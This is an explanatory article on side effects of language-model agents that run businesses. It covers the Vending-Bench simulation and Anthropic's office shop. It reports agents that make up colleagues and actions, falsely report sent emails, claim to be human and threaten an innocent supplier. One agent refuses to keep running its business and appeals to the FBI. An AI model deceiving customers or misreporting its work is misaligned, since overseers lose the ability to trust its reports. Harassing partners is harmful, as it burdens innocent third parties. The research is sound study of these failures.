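# Autonomy externalities: side effects when language-model agents run businesses over long periods

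## What a business agent is and what counts as a side effect

Autonomy externalities are the unintended effects of letting an AI system act without supervision. The phrase comes from experiments with business agents, which are language models that run a shop or similar business for weeks or months. These agents choose stock, set prices, write to suppliers and answer customers, and people review few of their decisions. A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, so everything a business agent does, such as changing a price or issuing a refund, starts as text.

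Since early 2025, researchers have put business agents in charge of simulated vending machines and then of real shops. Some agents invented colleagues, reported work they had never done or explained away their misconduct, and part of the harm fell on the people who dealt with them.

### The loop, the context window and the notes

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses nearly the same definition. A tool is ordinary software, such as an email program or a price list, that the model operates by writing a command in a fixed format.

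At each turn of the loop, a program sends the model its standing instructions and the recent history. The model writes a next step, such as a command to email a wholesaler. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the history and starts again.

Even a simple purchase takes an agent many turns. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, simulates a vending business. The agent searches for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. Replies arrive the next simulated day. The agent then sends an order with quantities, a delivery address and an account number, waits a few days for notice that the goods have arrived, and instructs a helper agent, which stands in for human labour, to fill the machine. Each command moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

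In this arrangement, the sentence "I have placed your order" and the order itself are separate pieces of text. Nothing in the basic loop ensures that they match, so an agent can tell a customer it has placed an order without ever placing it.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Backlund and Petersson mostly gave their agents the last 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), roughly the length of a novella. Anything older drops out of the window. Models recall a given fact less accurately as the window fills, which limits the benefit of a bigger one. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' design, which relates every token to every other, so 30,000 tokens make 900 million pairs.

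Agents therefore keep notes. The *Vending-Bench* agents had a scratchpad and two kinds of database. A coding agent's progress file does the same job, and Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, advises recording failed attempts there so that later sessions don't repeat them. Another method is compaction, in which the model summarises its own history and continues from the summary. Both methods require choosing what to keep, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that irreversible choices can cause failures, because it is hard to know which details later turns will need. The model also writes the notes itself, so weeks later it can mistake a false note for an accurate record. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and edits an agent's memories. Owners can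 review the edits first or have them applied automatically.

A model's scaffolding consists of the prompts, tools, notes and procedures around it. Scaffolding also gives the agent a role. The instructions in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the first simulation, name the agent Charles Paxton, describe it as an autonomous AI and tell it to expect no help from the company it works for.

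A person usually reads a chat model's answer before anything happens, but a business agent's answer is often itself the action, such as an email that makes a wholesaler start packing an order. The number of messages also matters. Suppose a model makes one serious false statement per thousand messages. A ten-message chat then has a 1% chance of containing one. A run of *Vending-Bench 2*, which is one complete trial, covers a simulated year in 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Even with 3,000 messages, the chance is 95%.

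That sum wrongly treats messages as independent. Researchers call a task long-horizon when it has hundreds or thousands of steps and early actions shape much later ones. In one run of the first simulation, the agent wrongly believed its orders had arrived, and its instructions to the helper to stock the machine then failed.

### Externalities, strict and loose

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, uses the standard example of pollution. A factory owner counts the direct costs of production but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the private cost is lower than the cost to society and the factory produces too much.

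Economists disagree about the remedy. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could bargain their way to a solution, which requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and equally informed parties. Helbling adds that decision makers also push costs onto others when nobody can establish who was responsible for the damage, which closely fits delegation.

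Anthropic applied the word "externalities" to agents in June 2025 in *Project Vend*, an account of a small shop that a Claude model ran in its San Francisco office. After describing how the agent had for a time claimed to be human, *Project Vend* called for attention to "the externalities of autonomy". It gave examples but no definition. Customers and co-workers might find such behaviour distressing, and an over-suspicious agent might endanger legitimate businesses. Many agents built on similar models may also go wrong for similar reasons, so that one odd failure becomes widespread.

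The term "autonomy externalities" is new and has no settled definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "externality of action" for what happens when an agent's order changes a vendor's book, a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash. *Delegation Rights* (2026) has a narrower list of costs to platforms and third parties, such as privacy leaks, fraud risk and system load. In its model, those costs shrink as the agent's side invests more. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the whole industry, and its externalities include AI's environmental costs and the cyberattacks that new models make easier, both of which can occur without an agent misbehaving.

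In the loose sense, an autonomy externality is any unintended effect of an agent's unsupervised conduct, no matter whom it affects. In the strict sense, the effect must harm people other than the agent's operator. The agent in *Project Vend* sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. This was an externality only in the loose sense, because the loss fell on the shop, and an economist would call it bad trading.

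Even the strict sense is slightly broader than the textbook definition of an externality, because a customer who buys from an agent is a party to the sale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* supplies a better test, which asks whether the person who bears the cost took part in the delegation. The customer didn't, because the owner alone chose to hand the shop to an agent.

### Three kinds of false account

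Many of these side effects start with a false statement. Three kinds of false statement recur, and all three appear in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines that AI agents ran in company offices.

An invented identity is a person, role, team or body that an agent makes up, for itself or for others. An Andon Labs employee asked one agent who made sure prices were fair. The agent described a four-member pricing and finance team that did not exist, and gave four names when the employee asked for them.

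A false action report is an untrue statement about what the agent has done, can do or has checked. In another exchange, an employee asked a vending-machine agent for the latest safety inspection document. The agent replied with a link and a list of findings and said it had also emailed the file, but neither the document nor the email existed. The same pattern appeared outside vending in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week trial in which twenty researchers interacted with agents on live systems. Several agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not.

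A rationalising story makes an error or misconduct look reasonable. One shop agent claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart for human approval. When an employee said he did not think the script existed, the agent said nobody could find a command for it because it ran on a backend server, then gave it a name and a list of inputs. A false action report had turned into a rationalising story within a few messages, and the three kinds often overlap in this way.

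### Confabulation or deception

A user can't tell from a false statement alone why a model made it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a food supplement. The model may lack the facts and produce something plausible. It may have contrary evidence but agree with the user out of sycophancy, a trained tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy. Or it may be using the false belief to pursue a goal, such as keeping the user engaged.

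Confabulation is a false account that fills a gap, with no sign that the agent represents it as false. Deception is a false statement that an agent makes while its own reasoning or records show the truth. Shi and colleagues define deception more broadly, as any output that systematically produces false beliefs, including a citation that the model made up because it had no real one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) leave intent aside and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This last approach is the most practical for business agents because it relies on evidence that an investigator can collect.

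The most useful evidence is the text that was in the model's context window when it wrote the sentence. If the agent tells a customer that a payment went through, and a tool result a few lines earlier reads "payment failed", that text contradicts the agent's claim. Reconstructing the text requires a complete log. Anthropic keeps an append-only log for its hosted agents, stored outside the context window.

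A false statement is harder to classify when the truth had dropped out of the agent's context window or was in a notes file the agent never opened. Andon Labs regards most of its agents' false statements as unintentional, and says they can arise when agents lose context or don't use their checking tools. Confabulation is the fairer word for these statements, though failing to check would be a poor excuse for a human shopkeeper.

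A second source of evidence is the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. In the case of the missing inspection document, the model wrote in its trace, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." This is about as clear as such evidence gets. A trace without such an admission proves much less, because it may leave out some of what drove the answer.

If the log and the trace are inconclusive, an investigator can remove the model's incentive to say something false, change as little else as possible, and ask again to see whether it now gives the true answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this neutral elicitation. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) bases its measures on a similar comparison, between the rate of false answers to plain questions and the rate when the model has a reason to lie. Ignorance alone should produce false answers in both conditions.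 Shi and colleagues add tests of whether an agent's later actions match its stated intentions, and methods that search a model's internal states for differences between what it represents as true and what it writes.

An investigator can learn very little from an agent's insistence that its story is true. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers asked three models for false content and then measured how likely the models thought their deceptive answers were to be true. These ratings averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, while the models' commitment to defending the same answers averaged between 0.21 and 0.52. So an agent that stands by its story under questioning may still rate that story as almost certainly false.

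### A lunch order that never went out

In a hypothetical case, an agent sells food in an office building. On Monday, a customer orders 40 boxed lunches for a Friday meeting and pays $480. The agent gets a $360 quote from a caterer, who agrees to reserve the ingredients. The agent then tells the customer that the lunches are on order, but never places the order with the caterer.

On Friday nothing arrives. The customer spends three hours chasing the delivery and finding replacements, which cost $640 at short notice. The caterer throws away $200 of fresh food and loses an hour. The owner refunds the $480, but the payment company keeps a $15 fee, and an employee spends half an hour on the complaint. The table lists losses relative to what would have happened if the agent had declined on Monday and the customer had bought lunch elsewhere for $480.

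| Who | Money lost | Hours lost | Total at $40 an hour | In the owner's accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $15 | 0.5 | $35 | Yes |
| Customer | $160 | 3 | $280 | No |
| Caterer | $200 | 1 | $240 | No |

The mistake costs $555, of which $520 (94%) does not appear in the owner's accounts. The owner also missed a profit of $120, which the accounts do not show as a loss either. That profit would have been the owner's own money, so missing it is a side effect only in the loose sense. A test that scores an agent on its final bank balance, as *Vending-Bench 2* does, would reflect the fee and the missed profit but none of the $520.

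Whether the agent confabulated or deceived doesn't change these sums, but it does affect the fix. If Monday's messages had dropped out of the context window and the agent filled the gap with a plausible answer, requiring it to look up the order before confirming might be enough. If the trace reads "not ordered yet, say it is done", the agent already had the information the lookup would supply, so the owner needs a control that blocks the confirmation until an order exists.

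The $520 stays out of the accounts only as long as nobody claims it. If the customer claims the extra $160 and the owner pays, that $160 is no longer an externality. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no liability rule can work without a record of the agent's decisions and actions, and here the owner holds that record. The customer at least knows that something went wrong. The caterer saw only an enquiry that led to no work, which is common, and so may never learn that there was anything to claim.

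## February 2025: breakdowns in a simulated vending business

The first recorded breakdowns of business agents over long periods happened in a simulation, where nobody could lose real money. When Backlund and Petersson published *Vending-Bench* in February 2025, language models could already answer doctoral-level questions but were poor digital colleagues. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that they lacked long-term coherence, the ability to stay on a sensible course over a long task. Running a vending machine was a suitable test of this because each task involved is easy. The test also had a safety purpose, since many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire money, but Backlund and Petersson did not design it to look for misconduct.

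### How the simulation worked

The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day to keep a twelve-slot machine at its location. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

Petersson explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the agents did not know about the message limit. Because the limit was on messages rather than days, an agent that did less each day got more days of sales.

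GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered the agent's emails to wholesalers in place of the real companies, using web search results about each one. It had no instruction to cheat the agent, but Andon Labs added adversarial suppliers in the later version of the test.

The simulation used a formula to calculate sales, and customers never wrote to the agent. GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. For example, if a drink sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, a 20% price increase to $2.40 reduces sales by 30%, to seven cans. The simulation then adjusted the sales figure for the weekday, month, weather and range of products, and added random noise.

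An agent's score was its net worth at the end, counting cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

### Large profits and runs without a sale

The table gives the results for nine models and one human. "Memory filled" marks the day on which the history reached the 30,000-token limit.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean items sold | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory filled |
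|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
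| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of more than four times its starting money, but its worst run sold nothing. In its best run, the agent tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But when the machine ran low, it mistakenly ordered new goods although it had plenty in storage, so part of its high net worth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

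Results varied widely from run to run, which the averages don't show. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had one very good run, but its other four failed within days without a sale.

The human participant, who had never seen the task, worked through a chat interface for five hours. Their result of $844.05 beat the worst run of every model. The comparison slightly favors the human, who made only one attempt, while each model made five and so had more chances of a bad one. The participant thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, which is plausible but only their own estimate.

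On average, o3-mini finished with a net worth $63 higher than the human's, but its sales also continued for longer. It gained about $4.70 for each day until sales stopped, compared with $5.10 for the human. Sonnet was still well ahead by this measure, gaining nearly $17 a day.

### One late delivery, many explanations

The failures usually began the same way. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later that day. It told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods were not in the inventory.

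At this point the agent only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery, or check the inventory again later. Instead, it looked for another cause and acted on the one it found. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location, when in fact it had not understood how to stock the machine. It looked into permits for a new site and arranged meetings with vendors about other locations. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent concluded that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

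In o3-mini's worst run, the agent first looked for someone to resolve the supposed delivery problem. Later it stopped writing its commands in the required format. It announced in plain English that it was advancing to the next day, but nothing happened, because the program recognised only properly formatted commands. These announcements, the simplest kind of false action report, continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

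### The closed business and the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. When restocking failed, the agent searched for emergency contact procedures and wrote to an "Executive Team" that did not exist. It also mistakenly thought that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. As this imaginary deadline approached, it announced that it was closing down.

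Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent tried to give up and save its remaining money, but that the simulation had no procedure for closing the business. The simulation therefore kept charging the $2 fee. The agent acted as if its announcement had closed the business, so it treated the fee as theft. It complained to "All Departments", then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "automated cyber financial crime". In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Petersson recalled that nobody had programmed the FBI to answer, and that the agent's messages grew more extreme when it got no reply.

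Whenever the agent replied without using a tool, the program sent it the same reminder to continue its mission. The agent refused, saying that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. After further reminders, it wrote a mock entry from a federal crime database, then declared that the business could not exist under the laws of physics. Its final message, number 1,076, was empty.

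The simulation was partly responsible for the breakdowns. Unlike a real shopkeeper, the agent could not close its business, and it kept receiving the same reminder to continue. Petersson accepted that the repeated reminder might be one reason agents broke down, but he thought a model that could be confused by it was far from superintelligence. *Vending-Bench* includes no runs without the reminder, so how much it contributed is unknown. However, the agent formed its false beliefs about the delivery and the ten-day rule before it tried to close the business.

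In its report to the FBI, the agent rationalised its own mistake as somebody else's crime. Nothing in the published messages suggests that the agent represented this story as false, so confabulation is a better word for it than deception.

The agent had lost very little money. One of its notices listed $24 stolen and $476 "under attack", which add up to the original $500. Sonnet's worst score was also $476, so this was almost certainly the same run. Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some of its runs, but this agent stopped running the business with most of its money left. Its $476 is higher than the average score of four other models. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test of agents that run vending machines, says more generally that one can learn little from final results alone about why agents succeed or fail.

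### Threats to a supplier who had delivered

In a run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, the agent's mistake affected a supplier named Adrian Everett. The goods arrived after the agent's only inventory check, so it believed that Everett had taken its money and sent nothing.

The agent emailed the supplier every day. The first messages gave 30 days' notice of legal action, and the notice period eventually shrank to one second. By then the agent was demanding $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. The claim later rose to $54,520.50. The agent also told its helper, which had tools for stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash, to prepare a "thermonuclear" small claims case and a press release.

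If the supplier had been real, this would have been an autonomy externality in the strict sense. He would have had to answer months of false accusations, and perhaps pay a lawyer, even though he had done his job. The agent's operator would have paid almost nothing, since emails are cheap to send and the daily fee was due anyway. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked which actions a human should review if only one or two checks were possible, Backlund chose outgoing email first.

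*LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, describes a similar failure to double-check. An agent searching a product catalogue fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, as if it had seen the whole catalogue.

### A recovery in the third person

A few runs broke down and later recovered. In one, an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared early that its business had failed and stopped giving useful answers. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story who listlessly ignored a new email.

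The agent began to return to work when the character in the story reluctantly checked its inbox. About 80 messages later, the agent noticed the date on an email it had seen before. The email had been sent after the failed attempt to restock, so the goods had arrived later than the agent had assumed. The agent told its helper to try again, and the machine started selling.

The breakdown ended when the agent compared two dates, using information that had been available to it for some time. The storytelling may have helped by breaking the pattern of identical refusals, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

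Backlund and Petersson call the worst of these episodes "meltdowns". *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) later gave the term a measurable definition, as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to looping, self-contradiction or invented tool results. Its detector computes the entropy of the agent's five most recent tool calls, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of calls that went to each tool. The entropy ranges from zero, when all five calls go to one tool, to a maximum when each goes to a different tool. A sharp rise above a set threshold counts as a meltdown. In tests of ten open models on programming, web research and document tasks, the strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%.

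This method finds agents that switch between tools without a plan. It would probably miss the best-known failures in *Vending-Bench*, because an agent that sends the same supplier an angry email every day, or uses no tools at all, has low entropy.

### Was the full memory to blame?

The context window was an obvious possible cause of the breakdowns, since long inputs and forgotten history can both lead to mistakes. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled.

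The date a model's memory filled was only weakly correlated with the date it stopped selling. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If a full memory caused the breakdown, models whose memory filled later should also have kept selling for longer. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Since the window stops growing at that point, Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not be the only explanation for the breakdowns.

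That modest conclusion holds up, but the correlation adds little support. With only nine averages, the 95% confidence interval around 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be clearly negative or strongly positive. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81. Its mean and worst results are identical in both net worth and items sold, so its figures may come from a single run.

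Even a correlation of 0.81 would not prove that memory was at fault. An agent that writes a lot each day fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer simulated days, so the two dates could be correlated without one causing the other. The date of the last sale is also an imperfect marker, because customers can keep buying from a stocked machine after the agent has stopped making sense.

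Forgetting is a separate possible cause from length, and the dates are weaker evidence against it. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory had filled, and for three of them the gap was six days or less. This is roughly what one would expect if agents failed once they began to lose older information.

A more direct experiment tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse. This counts against forgetting as the main cause, since agents with more memory forget less, and it fits the idea that long inputs hurt performance. But agents with only 10,000 tokens also declined over time. The experiment covered one fairly weak model with five runs per setting, so it provides little evidence about Sonnet.

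Financial pressure does not explain the failures well either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not improve. The agent tended to get stuck in a loop, waiting for the next day without trying to sell anything.

None of these tests changed the memory's contents while keeping its length the same. Late in the FBI run, much of the recent history consisted of the agent's claims that the business was closed and under attack, along with reminders it had refused to follow. A 30,000-token window filled with such material may harm the agent's performance more than one filled with sales figures. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of length and errors in a simple adding task by editing the model's past answers. They found that both a longer history and a history with more errors made later mistakes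 more likely.

The agents could have used their notes to correct false beliefs, but they rarely did. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never retrieved one. The human used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Extra memory doesn't always help, even when the scaffolding supplies it. Khanal and colleagues found that it either lowered scores on long tasks or made no difference for all ten of their models.

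By 2026, Backlund had adopted a view that is in tension with the original paper. He told Latent Space that the main lesson had almost been that very full context windows "crashed the models", and noted that AI companies were not yet training for long contexts at the time. He said that in the later version of the test, models now last the full simulated year every time. That improvement doesn't show whether full context windows caused the earlier failures, because newer models may be better at handling long histories, their own mistakes, or both.

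## Spring 2025: the office shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

A few weeks after Backlund and Petersson published their simulation, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the idea came up in a meeting between Andon Labs and Anthropic. A chart of the shop's net worth in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

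### The shop and its instructions

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs nicknamed the agent Claudius, which Petersson considered the closest human name to Claude. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, write emails and change the prices at the checkout. It also used Slack, a workplace messaging service, to talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Backlund called this contact with customers by far the biggest change from the simulation, because it gave people a way to trick the agent.

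In the published part of the instructions, Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit from it and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic also gave the agent a name, an email address and a "home office", which was also its main storeroom. It described Claudius as "a digital agent" and explained that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" could restock and inspect the machine for an hourly fee.

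The agent's email tool could not send real emails, though it appeared to. Andon Labs received the agent's orders and played the part of the wholesalers without telling it. Andon Labs also stepped in when an agent tried to make a large purchase. These arrangements kept some mistakes from reaching outsiders. Petersson recalled blocking an email in which a shop agent offered someone at MIT up to $1 million for "state of the art NLP algorithms", or language-processing software, to stock in its vending machine.

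### Friendly service and an invented payment account

Claudius did some of the job well. It found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service at an employee's suggestion and refused requests for dangerous goods. But it did not make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

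Claudius was also easy to talk into discounts. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius lost the most money on tungsten cubes, small blocks of very heavy metal that became a craze in the office after one employee asked for one. It quoted prices without any research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Its net worth fell by 17% in one day in April, according to the New Yorker journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus in *What Is Claude?* (2026).

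Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to insufficient scaffolding, and suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. The shop later did better with newer models and better tools.

Nearly all of these losses fell on the shop itself. The exception was that, for a time, Claudius told customers to send their money to an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. A customer who did so could have paid a stranger and still owed the shop, though Anthropic does not mention anyone losing money this way. The instruction comes closest to a false action report, because it implied that Claudius could collect payments through the account.

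### From a restocking dispute to a blue blazer

The identity episode grew out of customers' complaints about late deliveries. Lewis-Kraus said in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026) that the delays were mostly Claudius's own fault. Claudius wrote to Andon Labs in formal business language, and Backlund answered in very short, casual messages. Claudius then complained to the company's management about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone".

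On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody called Sarah worked there. Claudius had invented her, and its account of the conversation was a false action report. When a real employee pointed out the mistake, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services", though this threat was not itself a false report.

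Claudius made another false report about its own actions when it said it had phoned Andon Labs' main office to complain. Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company did not have a main office.

That night, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The signing was a false action report and also a rationalising story, because a remembered visit would explain how Claudius knew of an office that Backlund said did not exist. Petersson recalled that Claudius brought up the signing while accusing Andon Labs of breaking their agreement. Claudius had also invented an identity for itself, since only someone with a body could have made the visit.

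Claudius was also writing to customers at the time, and Petersson said the human persona "trickled" into those chats. On the morning of 1 April, Claudius promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In one Slack message it claimed to be standing at the vending machine already. Claudius had no body, so it was misreporting its actions as well as its identity.

Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or make deliveries. Claudius at first insisted that it was a real person, then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic has not published these emails, so it is unclear whether they contained further false accounts. One of the *Vending-Bench* agents had similarly appealed to the FBI.

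The episode ended with another invention, a meeting with Anthropic security that Claudius recorded in its notes but that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Nobody at either company had planned such a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation, apologised to its customers and stopped claiming to be human. The meeting was a false action report, and the joke was a rationalising story, the most elaborate of the episode.

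It is harder to tell whether Claudius was confabulating or deceiving people. Anthropic stresses in its footnotes that the standing instructions explicitly told Claudius it was digital. Its claim to be human contradicted text in its own context window, which would normally suggest deception. But Claudius had little to gain from the claim, and it recorded the invented meeting in its private notes as well as telling staff about it. The published accounts include no reasoning trace in which it acknowledges the truth.

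Confabulation fits these facts better, though private notes are weaker evidence than they seem. Backlund, for example, described a shop agent that emailed itself a fake order confirmation and then forwarded it to Andon Labs as proof.

### What might have set it off

The instructions gave Claudius a name, an email address, a home office and a business, all of which a person can have. Only the phrase "digital agent" indicated that it was not a person. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) later cited Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer as an example of the human-like characters that models adopt by default.

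But Claudius had the same instructions all month. Although they may have made it more likely to claim to be human, something else must have changed for the claim to appear on 31 March and disappear a day or so later.

One possible cause is that the agent discovered people had misled it. Anthropic acknowledged that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive", and that Claudius had noticed some of them. For example, its instructions said it was communicating by email when it was using Slack. This could help explain why Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs, since some of its suspicion would have been justified. It does much less to explain Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer. Anthropic has not said whether Claudius noticed the discrepancy before the episode or during it.

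Petersson blamed the quarrel with Backlund. He said Claudius began to write as a human in that conversation, when it recalled signing the contract, and kept doing so in its other conversations. This plausibly explains how the claim spread, but the explanation would be stronger if someone had replayed the conversation with politer replies from Backlund to see whether Claudius still claimed to be human.

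The date is a third possible explanation. Seeing "1 April" might prompt a model to behave strangely, since its training data includes many April Fool's jokes. The chart of the shop's net worth covers 36 days. A two-day episode starting at a random point in that period would include 1 April about 6% of the time, so coincidence is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

The start of the episode doesn't fit this theory well, because it came the day before and a complaint about restocking doesn't work well as a joke. The date may have affected only the ending, by giving the agent an excuse that would not have worked a week later.

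The recovery is just as hard to explain. Petersson, who stressed that he was no expert, guessed that the notes of the invented meeting had happened to cancel out the effect of the earlier text. This guess has some logic, because by 1 April the agent's history contained its own claims to be human, while its instructions and its customers contradicted them. The story of a joke accounted for both, so the model could continue as a digital shopkeeper without retracting anything it had written.

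The Gemini agent in *Vending-Bench* had also recovered after a period of storytelling, by relying on two real dates. Claudius instead relied on an event that had never happened, and its notes now falsely recorded that someone at Anthropic had tampered with it. If Claudius consulted that record weeks later, it might wrongly distrust its owner.

Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it did not understand what had triggered the confusion or how Claudius had recovered. In November, an interviewer in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* asked how the agent could have come to think it wore a blazer and tie. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said the company was working on such questions, "but we just genuinely don't know".

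### The costs Anthropic foresaw

Anthropic treated the episode as a warning about what could happen if agents ran many businesses, and it named three costs.

It first mentioned distress to customers and co-workers, and there was a little of this in the office. Petersson said someone became very uncomfortable when Claudius kept insisting it was a real person. These customers worked at an AI company and knew they were writing to a model. A member of the public might not know, and might wait at the machine for a man in a blazer. Security staff could also lose time, because an agent with a working email account would have reached them with every message.

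Anthropic's second concern was unjust suspicion of business partners. Claudius had threatened to replace Andon Labs within hours of inventing Sarah, and Backlund said Claudius tried to get the company fired a couple of times. Andon Labs was in no danger because it was helping to run the experiment. For the same reason, harm to Andon Labs would not strictly count as an externality, but harm to an ordinary restocking firm would. Such a firm could lose a contract over a conversation that none of its employees had, and it would have no way to find out what it was accused of.

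Anthropic saw a resemblance to other findings that its models could be righteous and over-eager enough to put legitimate businesses at risk. Its footnotes cite, as an example, the section on "high-agency behavior" in the Claude 4 system card, the safety report for the next generation of its models.

The third side effect would arise if many agents built on similar models went wrong for similar reasons. Suppose 1,000 shops each have an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of an identity episode on any given day. If the episodes are independent, there is about one a day, and a restocking company that serves all the shops can deal with it. If every agent reacts to the same trigger, there may be no trouble for years and then 1,000 accusations in one morning. The average number of episodes per day is the same in both cases, but the company might not survive the second case. A date would be an especially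 bad trigger because it reaches every agent at once.

Project Vend could not test this because its office shop had only one shopkeeper. It is still a reasonable inference, since many companies rely on a few AI models.

Anthropic also worried that competent agents might take people's jobs or earn money for criminals. Neither harm would require a malfunction like the shopkeeper's claim to be a person.

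### One episode, told by the people who ran the shop

Anthropic warned against predicting a future full of identity crises from this one example. The episode shows that a business agent can behave this way, but it gives almost no information about how often. If such episodes occur at a steady rate, one in about a month is consistent, at 95% confidence, with rates from one every three years to more than five a month.

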